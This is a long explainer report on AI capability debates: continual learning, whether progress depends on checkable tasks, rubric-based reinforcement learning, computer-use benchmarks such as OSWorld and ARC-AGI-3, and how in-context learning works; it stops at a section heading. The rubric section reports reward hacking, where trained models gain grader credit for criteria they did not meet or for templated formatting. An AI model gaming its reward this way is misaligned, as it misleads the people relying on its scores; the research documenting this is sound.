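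Forgetting has a different cause. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model stores its knowledge across the whole network, so training it on something new tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the weights after release prevents this, but also prevents lasting learning. For tool use, that is often only a nuisance, because a model that has worked out an unfamiliar program can read the manual again the next day. It is a bigger problem for long projects, where much of the value lies in knowing what has already failed and why, and few people write all of that down. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel still maintained that an AI could not do a whole job as well as a person if it could carry over only its own notes between sessions.

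The strongest version of the case for a new way of learning is that continual learning alone would achieve little, because models that stopped forgetting would still learn slowly. Patel's example on the Dwarkesh Podcast is the Tab model in the code editor Cursor, which predicts a programmer's next edit. It keeps learning after release, but it learns the same thing for everyone, from more than 400 million requests a day. A programmer who made 1,000 requests a day would need about 1,100 years to supply that many. A model that updated its weights every night from one employee's work might remember all of it and still hardly improve. In-context learning is efficient but doesn't last, and a system that replaced an employee would need to learn efficiently and retain what it learned. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such a system would also have to gather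 its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

The claim about concepts is harder to make precise. A system might learn every existing idea quickly, forget none of them and still never produce a new one. This inability would hardly affect its use of tools, since a tool's designers have already supplied the concepts and usually explain them in a manual. It would matter more in long projects that fail because everyone is describing the problem badly. For example, doctors who grouped fevers by their symptoms could keep careful records for decades and make little progress until someone thought of germs.

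The evidence has changed most on this claim. Patel recalls asking Amodei, about two years earlier, why models that knew so much didn't connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. By late 2026 they were doing so regularly in mathematics, and one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord now claims more narrowly that there is very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel mentions a more direct test of this, which would train a model only on text written before 1700 and measure how quickly it arrived at general relativity. That theory depends on concepts that nobody had then.

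### Who still holds this view in late 2026

Chollet's definition makes no forecast, so the results of 2026 can't refute it and can only show whether models are acquiring skills from less experience than before. Sutskever said in the 2025 interview that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps five to twenty years away. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that Sutskever's company had raised $7 billion and might soon present its first product. If its model needs far less training data than rival models do, that will be evidence for his diagnosis.

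Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, still firmly holds this view. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep learning from its own experience. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

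Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything, by 2030. In early 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He had previously found it very implausible that automated researchers could discover how to learn efficiently while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. He changed his mind after seeing how far a system could get in mathematics through persistence and by combining known ideas. He thinks the same strengths are useful in AI research, since companies care more about whether a training method works than about why.

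Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recorded eleven days later, still thinks that weak learning makes models less useful at work. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, he now expects automated AI research to fix the weakness. Both views can be true only if AI research does not depend on the kind of learning that editing his videos does.

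## The view that progress depends on tasks whose results can be checked

Mathematics is also easier to score than video editing, because a program can check a proof line by line, while nobody can tell within minutes whether an edit will please an audience. A third view is that this difference largely decides how soon AI systems gain each ability. Its supporters expect tool use, efficient learning and long-term planning to improve quickly on tasks where a computer can score the result, and slowly elsewhere. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, rejects this view in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026), but calls it the most common argument he hears against imminent superintelligence.

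### How a weak score slows training

Reinforcement learning needs a score that separates a model's better attempts from its worse ones. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model tries the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. For a pass-or-fail task that the model passes 1% of the time, the chance of at least one pass in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, so the model learns nothing from most groups. Developers can tolerate these wasted attempts when each one takes minutes.

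A late score is harder to learn from, even if it is accurate, because it covers many decisions at once. If a project's outcome depends on *n* equally important choices, each with two options, then each choice accounts for only 1/*n* of the variation in the outcome. To detect the effect of one choice with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), a developer needs about 4*n* attempts, which is 40 for ten choices and 4,000 for a thousand.

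Disputed scores cause a different problem, because the grader may prefer the worse answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, an unbiased grader picks the better of two attempts only 75% of the time. Averaging several gradings reduces the noise but not any bias they share. If they all favor long answers, for example, training will produce long answers.

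Human experts also grade inconsistently. In both 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

A goal that takes months to pursue has all of these problems and also allows few attempts. A computer running without a break produces 17,520 scores a year on half-hour coding tasks but only two on six-month projects, and the developer may well have moved on to a newer model by the time each of those two arrives.

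A long software project can have tests at every stage, so length alone is not the obstacle. On this view, each of the three abilities should arrive unevenly, first in tasks whose results can be checked. A model might soon operate an unfamiliar spreadsheet program correctly but still make poor choices about what to show the board. It might pass an exam on a textbook after one reading but take far longer to learn an editor's taste.

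### The "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their essay charts how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects, and it announces STABL, a research organization meant to take both seriously. In their account, many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions and procedures take only the obstacles seriously.

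The essay also claims that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the transformation of society more than the speed of progress in capabilities will. For instance, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and his co-authors want to ask how testing could become faster, rather than simply accept the delay. A forecaster could accept this claim without accepting the chasm, or accept the chasm without this claim. If organizations are the main limit, an AI system could have all three abilities for years before they made much difference to the economy.

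The most detailed evidence for the chasm is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, a group that includes Kapoor and Narayanan. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers, with six days, $3,000 in model credits and extra computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. In dozens of rounds of review, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

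The study was small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one question with a different model and scaffold reproduced nearly all the failures, which makes it less likely that a fault in the scaffold caused them. But some of the failures had little to do with whether results can be checked. The agents broke strict limits on paper length and left more than half of their model credits unspent, both of which a program could easily check.

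A measurable target doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents could measure how well each attempt worked, but they still had to think of better ideas, and their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains.

Todd's main objection is that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks harder to verify. The rejected papers can't settle this, because they measure the gap only once, and it takes at least two measurements to show that a gap is growing. The same goes for the evaluator METR's finding, reported by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), that models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

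### More code, but few more releases

The claim about organizations has better evidence, most of it from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work with a developer supervising; and agents that complete a task alone.

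The researchers could not assign the tools at random, so they matched each developer who adopted one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. As a check, they applied the method to the adoption of two non-AI programming tools and found very small effects.

The table gives the estimated level of each activity after adoption of all three generations, relative to its level without them. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, a pull request proposes adding changes to a project, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

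| Activity | Level after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The number of new apps also grew in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them.

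Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. If human effort stays fixed and 1% more code would at first raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by a factor of only (1 − 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.26.

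Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck at 718 firms. After the firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Some of the delay may therefore come from the quality of the agents' code, not only from a shortage of reviewers.

The 180% and 30% figures describe partly different developers, because the estimate for releases leaves out everyone who had released nothing in the eleven weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample. The agents date from 2025, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks. The study measured what people produced with AI, so it is much better evidence about organizations than about what AI could do alone.

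In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI research. They cite Amdahl's law, by which speeding up a share *p* of some work by a factor *s* speeds up the whole by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI made half of the research a hundred times faster, the whole would go about twice as fast; if it did so for 90%, the whole would go about nine times as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends on how much of AI research resists automation, and nobody has a good measurement of that.

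### Scoring open-ended work with rubrics

Opponents of this view reply that developers can create scores for work that has no single right answer. The developers, or experts they hire, write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a second model judges whether an answer meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation, in which the score is the weight of the good criteria met plus the weight of the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight.

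A rubric for a report that recommends a supplier might give 5 points for comparing costs over three years, 3 for mentioning late deliveries and 2 for not inventing any figures. A report that compares costs and invents nothing but overlooks the deliveries scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary checkable task is a rubric with one criterion. Having several criteria helps with the problem of wasted groups, because a group of 16 imperfect reports will usually get a range of scores even if none is good enough to use.

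Training of this kind works, and some of what a model learns carries over to other tasks. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), researchers trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 workplace tasks with rubrics written by experts. Its score on new tasks of the same kind rose by 11.4 percentage points. The model also gained 7.4 points on an outside test of customer service and 6.8 points on an outside test of long tool-use tasks, according to *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026). In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a small model trained with rubrics gained more than 8 points on difficult science questions but improved less in mathematics.

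Transfer can also cross fields. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a model trained on 363 professional tasks, none of them in software engineering, improved on two software-engineering tests. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes what carried over from training on 1,700 coding tasks as "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of a subject. These results give some support to the view that practice produces general habits.

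But most of the tests in these experiments also have checkable results, and so do many of the rubrics. One Corecraft criterion is whether an answer mentions that a computer's power supply is too weak for its graphics card, which is a matter of fact. The experiments show that rubrics can extend training to messier office work, but they provide much less evidence about questions on which competent people disagree.

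Mahmoud and colleagues trained small models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader, then had a panel of three leading models check the grading. With the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria in medicine at the start of training and 65% by the end, so the trained model was increasingly getting credit for things it hadn't done. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

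A better grader solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader, while judges without it preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a model always counts as "well-organized" because it opens every answer with a bulleted summary. The paper proposes a one-line change to the scoring that reduces the reward for such templates. Fixes like this can help when a rubric is too predictable, but they can't add a criterion that nobody thought of.

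Rubrics for original research are even harder to write. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories described unpublished ideas for following up a paper and listed conditions that any good attempt must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. The scientists could write the conditions because the ideas came from their own work. For a six-month project, a grader would have to judge in the first week whether a plan was promising, which is much of the skill the training is supposed to teach.

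Todd argues that tasks vary in how verifiable they are, so the standard techniques still work on tasks that are harder to check but take longer. This seems right for much professional work. His examples include a test in which models rate philosophical arguments and researchers compare the ratings with those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. However, researchers can chart progress only on tasks they have found a way to score, so the least checkable work tends to be missing from the evidence on both sides.

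### What would count against this view

New proofs and faster programs would not count against this view, because it predicts them. A better test is to repeat the experiment with unpublished papers every few months, using new questions and graders who don't know which papers an AI wrote. If open-ended work kept reaching the standard of checkable work about two years later, the gap between them would not be growing. AI as Normal Technology reports plans to repeat the experiment regularly, though two papers at a time will give a very noisy trend.

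Another test would be to train a model only on checkable tasks, then have experts compare its open-ended work, without using a rubric, with that of the same model before the training. If the trained model's work were consistently better, that would mean good judgement can develop without being scored directly. For long-term planning, the evidence would be repeated success at projects that last months and offer no reliable score along the way.

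A jump in software releases would mainly count against the claim about organizations, because firms could have learned to review code faster with no change in what AI can do. If agents did the reviewing, and users were as satisfied with the software as before, the jump would count against both claims.

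## Can AI systems master tools they have not met before?

All three views allow for rapid progress in tool use. They differ on tools that a model has never practised with, because general habits would carry over to those tools but separately trained skills would not.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model only outputs text, so it needs the scaffold to run a search or open a file. Before the task starts, the scaffold puts a description of each tool into the context window, giving the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. A currency converter's description might list an amount, two currency codes and a date.

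Suppose a user asks what a $250 hotel bill from March 3 came to in euros. The model outputs a structured request, which is text in a fixed format that an ordinary program can read:

`convert(amount=250, from="USD", to="EUR", date="3 March")`

The scaffold recognizes the format, pauses the model and passes the request to the currency service. The service accepts dates only in the form 2026-03-03, so it rejects the request. The scaffold adds the error message to the context window and runs the model again. The window now contains the failed request and the reason it failed, so the model outputs the same request with the date corrected. The service returns, say, 230. The scaffold adds this to the window, and the model writes that the bill came to about €230.

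The model recovered easily because the service reported the mistake. If the model had swapped the two currencies, the service would have converted 250 euros into dollars and returned a plausible number with no error message. The model would then have had to detect that the answer was too large.

In principle, a model can use a new tool without training on it, as soon as the scaffold supplies a description. Since late 2024, many companies have published descriptions in a shared format, the Model Context Protocol, so that one scaffold can connect a model to many services. A short description is enough for a currency converter but far too little for an accounting program with hundreds of menus. Many programs have no such description because their makers expected people, not models, to use them.

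### Reading the screen

Computer use lets a model operate software without a written description of it. The scaffold gives the model a screenshot, and the model outputs an action, such as a click at specific coordinates or text to type. The scaffold carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, contrasts this with building a dedicated connection for every application. The same few actions work in any program with a visual interface, including programs new to the model.

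The drawback is that a single request turns into many actions. To file one expense, a model might open a menu, click a field, type an amount, pick a date from a pop-up calendar and check the total. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that agents of that period spent between 75% and 94% of their time on planning and reflection, the steps in which the scaffold calls the model to choose an action or review the last one. These calls also became slower as a task went on.

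To use a computer, a model has to find the right spot on the screen and know how the program works, for example which menu contains the command it needs. Finding the spot is much less of an obstacle than it used to be. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a given button or icon in screenshots of professional software. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model still missed about one target in 14.

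### From one browser to a whole computer

WebGPT, in December 2021, had a single tool, a text browser. OpenAI recorded people answering questions with the browser, trained the model to imitate them, and then reinforced the kinds of answer that people preferred. ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022, needed no training on the tool. Their prompt included a few examples that alternated between a sentence or two of reasoning and an action, such as searching Wikipedia, and the model continued the pattern.

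For Toolformer, in 2023, researchers at Meta had a model produce its own training examples. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. In symbols, they kept it when

*L*₋ − *L*₊ ≥ *τ*

where *L*₊ is the prediction error with the call and its result, *L*₋ is the lower of the errors with no call and with a call but no result, and *τ* is a threshold. A calculator's answer placed just before the total of a long sum would pass this test. A search for a fact the model already knew would not. Toolformer learned to use five tools but couldn't feed the output of one into another.

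That spring, hobbyists built programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which ran GPT-4 in a loop, connected it to tools like web search, and had it write its own list of subtasks. The programs drew enormous attention, but often repeated the same step and rarely finished anything complicated.

OSWorld, released in 2024, made it possible to score agents on a real computer. Each of its 369 tasks starts from a prepared state, and a script checks the result. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, reports that in the original results people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. The models' main problems were locating things on the screen and not knowing how the software worked. The people were computer science students who had not used the software before, so their score partly measures how well people use unfamiliar tools.

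According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the lab made major repairs to the test in July 2025 and dealt with more than 300 faults, including tasks that had broken because websites changed. By August 2026, the best agent on the repaired version had scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a single run, with at most 100 steps per task and no option to write code instead of clicking. The human score dates from before the repair, so the exact margin over people is unreliable. Still, in a little over two years, agents have gone from far below human level to roughly at or above it on short tasks in common software.

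### Longer jobs in several programs

XLANG Lab released a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the test has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task the agent must submit a reimbursement claim, and in another it must fill out a student visa application. An agent may take up to 500 steps per task. A script checks an average of about 27 points per task, and the agent must pass every check to complete the task in full. The partial score is the average share of checks passed.

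The table shows some of the results that the company Steel had collected by late November 2026. Snorkel AI and Simular helped create the test.

| System | Partial score | Completed in full | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors, official settings |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
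| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The runs use different versions of the test, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between the two columns of scores is more informative. Muse Spark completed 32% of the tasks and had a partial score of 66.9%, so it passed about half of the checks on the tasks it failed to complete ((66.9 − 32)/68). Passing half of the checks is worth much less than doing half of the job, because someone who receives a visa application with several wrong entries has to go through all of it to find them. Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but completes fewer tasks, and most employers would prefer Opus.

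Agents are already fast. Using a simulation on the offline tasks, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person with 1.6 hours would have time to run the agent and then check its work. People may use such systems this way for a while.

Two other tests of office work show similar progress. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers multistep professional tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. In November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, although Fable's result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. On AutomationBench, where agents carry out workflows across several business applications, OpenAI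 reports that the score more than doubled from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the test will not stay hard for long.

### Tools that come without instructions

None of these tests isolates the effect of a tool being unfamiliar. Even a model that has never encountered ExpenseFlow, the system in the reimbursement task, has seen many expense forms.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the puzzle tests that Chollet began in 2019, gets closer. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo action and a click, but is not told what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine what the player worked out in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers kept the games from resembling one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and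 was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also required that a million steps of random play not beat any level after the first.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with the median among people who finished the same level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people could solve every game in a study of 458 participants. AI systems scored very low at first. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

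In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard scaffold carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, while the other also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long sessions. With the second scaffold, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The scaffold mattered more than how long the model thought. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting with the second scaffold and at most 62.7% with the standard one.

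This suggests that the spring's very low scores partly reflected the test conditions, since even a clever player will do badly if they forget after every move why they made it. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI also estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games, not the 100% that "solvable by people" might suggest. The baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed to finish it.

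Vision accounts for some of the rest. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from before Astra, cleared every level. People also lost their advantage in the number of steps. The conversion may have made the games easier in other ways, since it may have revealed which cells belong together. Still, models could apparently often work out the rules of an unfamiliar game once they could tell what was on the board.

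The ARC Prize Foundation argued in the spring that a model's ability to reason, unlike a person's, is tied to the subjects its training covered. The September results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim. They also count against the idea that AI systems always need far more experience than people to learn something new, at least when the whole experience fits into one session.

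The model may already have been familiar with similar games. Developers had months to practise with the public games and could have made thousands more like them. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the correct colour codes without being told them. The scored games are private and differ from the public ones, which limits how much such practice could help.

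The bigger problem is that these games differ so much from office software. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. An accounting program has hundreds of controls, and some send payments that the undo key won't reverse. Supporters of the third view would add that in a game, the player finds out at once when a level is finished.

Evidence on undocumented software comes from SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's core logic without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With four attempts per task, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. A system this good at reverse engineering should depend less on manuals. However, an agent using a company's website normally sees only the pages, not the program behind them, and an agent that knows how a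 program calculates depreciation would still need other information to decide which assets to depreciate.

Robots are a more distant kind of tool. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists substantial progress in robotics. The passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) describe Fable 5.2 controlling physical robots in tasks it had never explicitly trained on, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. It is unclear from the phrase "never explicitly" how much similar material the training contained. But if skills transfer, one would expect a general model to beat specialized ones.

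### Tools that a model builds

People also make tools when the ones they have don't suit the job. ARC Prize ran Astra in another scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code while it played. The model built a different set of tools for each game, including programs that read the board, searched for good moves and kept notes. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program that found routes, then added one for the rules of combat, one that modelled the guards' patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the board. The last program is the most impressive because it would reveal a misunderstanding of the rules before it led to serious mistakes.

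The human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad, so these runs can't be compared with theirs. Without the code sandbox, Astra still invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for colours.

An agent can also avoid having to master a clumsy interface by building a tool. Suppose a company needs to enter 1,000 invoices, each of which takes 12 clicks or keystrokes, and an agent gets one action in a thousand wrong. Entering them through the interface takes 12,000 actions and produces about 12 errors scattered among the invoices. A script that enters all of them might contain one bug, which the agent could find by testing it on the first five invoices. Without that test, all 1,000 could be wrong. Agents that can carry out large software projects should find such a script easy to write, but many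 business systems don't let scripts reach their data, and on those systems the agent would still have to use the interface.

### What agents still get wrong

Some failures begin with errors in visual perception. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and kept a question and its variants only if at least three out of four people had answered the original correctly.

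The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, so the top models no longer do worse than a typical person. The models are weaker on consistency. The top five averaged 85.8% on the strictest score, which requires four correct answers in a row to each of four close variants of a question, 16 in all.

Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the total, and miscounted objects 23%. Since 58% of the questions included an image, the visual share would have been large even if images were no harder than text. The small effect of extra thinking on vision scores is better evidence that perception is a separate weakness. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the thinking effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from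 high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points in mathematics and related tasks but by only 3.1 points in vision.

The models had no tools and gave each answer in one go, so the exam is only indirect evidence about computer use. An agent can enlarge part of a screenshot or read a table's contents with code, but small errors matter more over a long job. Steel reports an average of about 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0. If an agent misread one screen in a hundred, only about 4% of tasks of that length would be free of misreadings (0.99³¹⁸), and the agent would have to catch its mistakes in the others. This weakness may not last long, since GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score on the vision questions was 90.2%, close to its 92.4% overall.

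Other failures come from losing track of the task. According to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, leading agents completed almost none of the longest tasks in OSWorld 2.0, however many steps they could take. They repeated work, missed updates and followed outdated plans. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of all the tasks whether its limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps, so a shortage of steps alone does not explain its failures. Agents in the early tests also tended to guess when they should have asked the user. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome.

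Very few of these failures come from trouble operating the controls, which was the main problem in 2024. An agent that files a claim under last month's policy, after a message has announced a new one, has used the expense system correctly but failed to apply the new policy. Neither a better test of clicking nor more practice with the expense system would reveal this problem.

### What would settle the question

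The accounting test from the start of this report would still be a good one, with some additions. The program would have to stay secret until the day of the test. The evaluators would need perhaps a dozen such programs, since a single one might resemble a common program. The people and the agents would get the same amount of time, and only fully completed work would count.

It would also help to have both groups do equivalent jobs in software they already know. Suppose people complete 80% of the jobs in a familiar program and 60% in a new one, while an agent completes 85% and 40%. Unfamiliarity lowers the agent's score by 45 points and people's by only 20, even though the agent does better in the familiar program. The agent would have mastered new tools when its score dropped no more than people's did and was at least as high as theirs in the new programs.

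Repeating the test without the manuals would measure the kind of exploration that ARC-AGI-3 requires, but in software where some mistakes can't be undone. The dozen programs should include a few with unusual designs. If an agent matched people on a new spreadsheet but fell far behind on a program unlike any other on the market, it would still be relying mainly on practice with similar software.

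## Can a model learn a subject by reading it once?

A manual helps an agent use a new program only if the agent can learn from reading it. The case for current methods also depends on this ability, because an expensive training run is worthwhile only if the finished model learns well in each session. This section covers how much a model can learn from material in its context window while its weights stay fixed, not whether that learning outlasts the session.

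### How a model learns with fixed weights

In-context learning relies on attention, the part of a language model that lets each new step draw on earlier text. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it adds to its calculation. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share that goes to token *i* is

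*a*ᵢ = e^(*q*·*k*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*q*·*k*ⱼ)

where *q* is the query, *k*ᵢ is the key of token *i*, and the sum covers every token the model can draw on. The same weights produce the queries, keys and values for any text. If a manual says that disputed payments go in the "amber ledger", those words get keys and values of their own, and a later question about a disputed payment can find them. A large model performs many such comparisons at once, in units called attention heads, and repeats the process over dozens of layers.

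Researchers know this arithmetic exactly, but according to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) they do not fully understand how it produces learning. Some accounts focus on particular attention heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, so after one mention of "Mrs Ostrander", the word "Mrs" makes "Ostrander" more likely. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), explains how induction heads form in small two-layer models and finds that the training time needed grows with the square of the context length. Other heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. After a few pairs such as hot and cold, they would carry something like "give the opposite". *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites a comparison by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, which found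 that larger models rely mainly on function-vector heads to learn from a few examples. Induction heads may be an early stage in the development of function-vector heads.

Another account compares in-context learning to training. Suppose a prompt gives the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and asks about 3. A simple program that predicts *y* = *wx*, starting from *w* = 0, could take one step of gradient descent on the examples. With a step size of 0.2, *w* becomes 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4), or 2, and the prediction is 6. The same prediction can be written as

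0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6

This is a sum of the earlier answers, each multiplied by how well its input matches the new one. An attention layer computes the same sum, apart from the exponential, with the inputs as keys and the answers as values. It can therefore have the effect of a training step without changing the model's weights. *When Context Sticks* describes proofs that suitably built models can perform several such steps and can choose between methods depending on the prompt. These proofs show what a model could do, but a trained model may do something different.

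In the Bayesian account, the model has learned from its training how likely various tasks are, and it uses the examples to infer which one it has been given. The example 2 → 4 fits both doubling and squaring, but adding 3 → 9 rules out doubling. This account is compatible with the others because it describes the result of the calculation, not the parts that perform it. If a model mostly recognizes tasks it already knows, though, it should have trouble with a subject unlike anything in its training.

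### A language from one book

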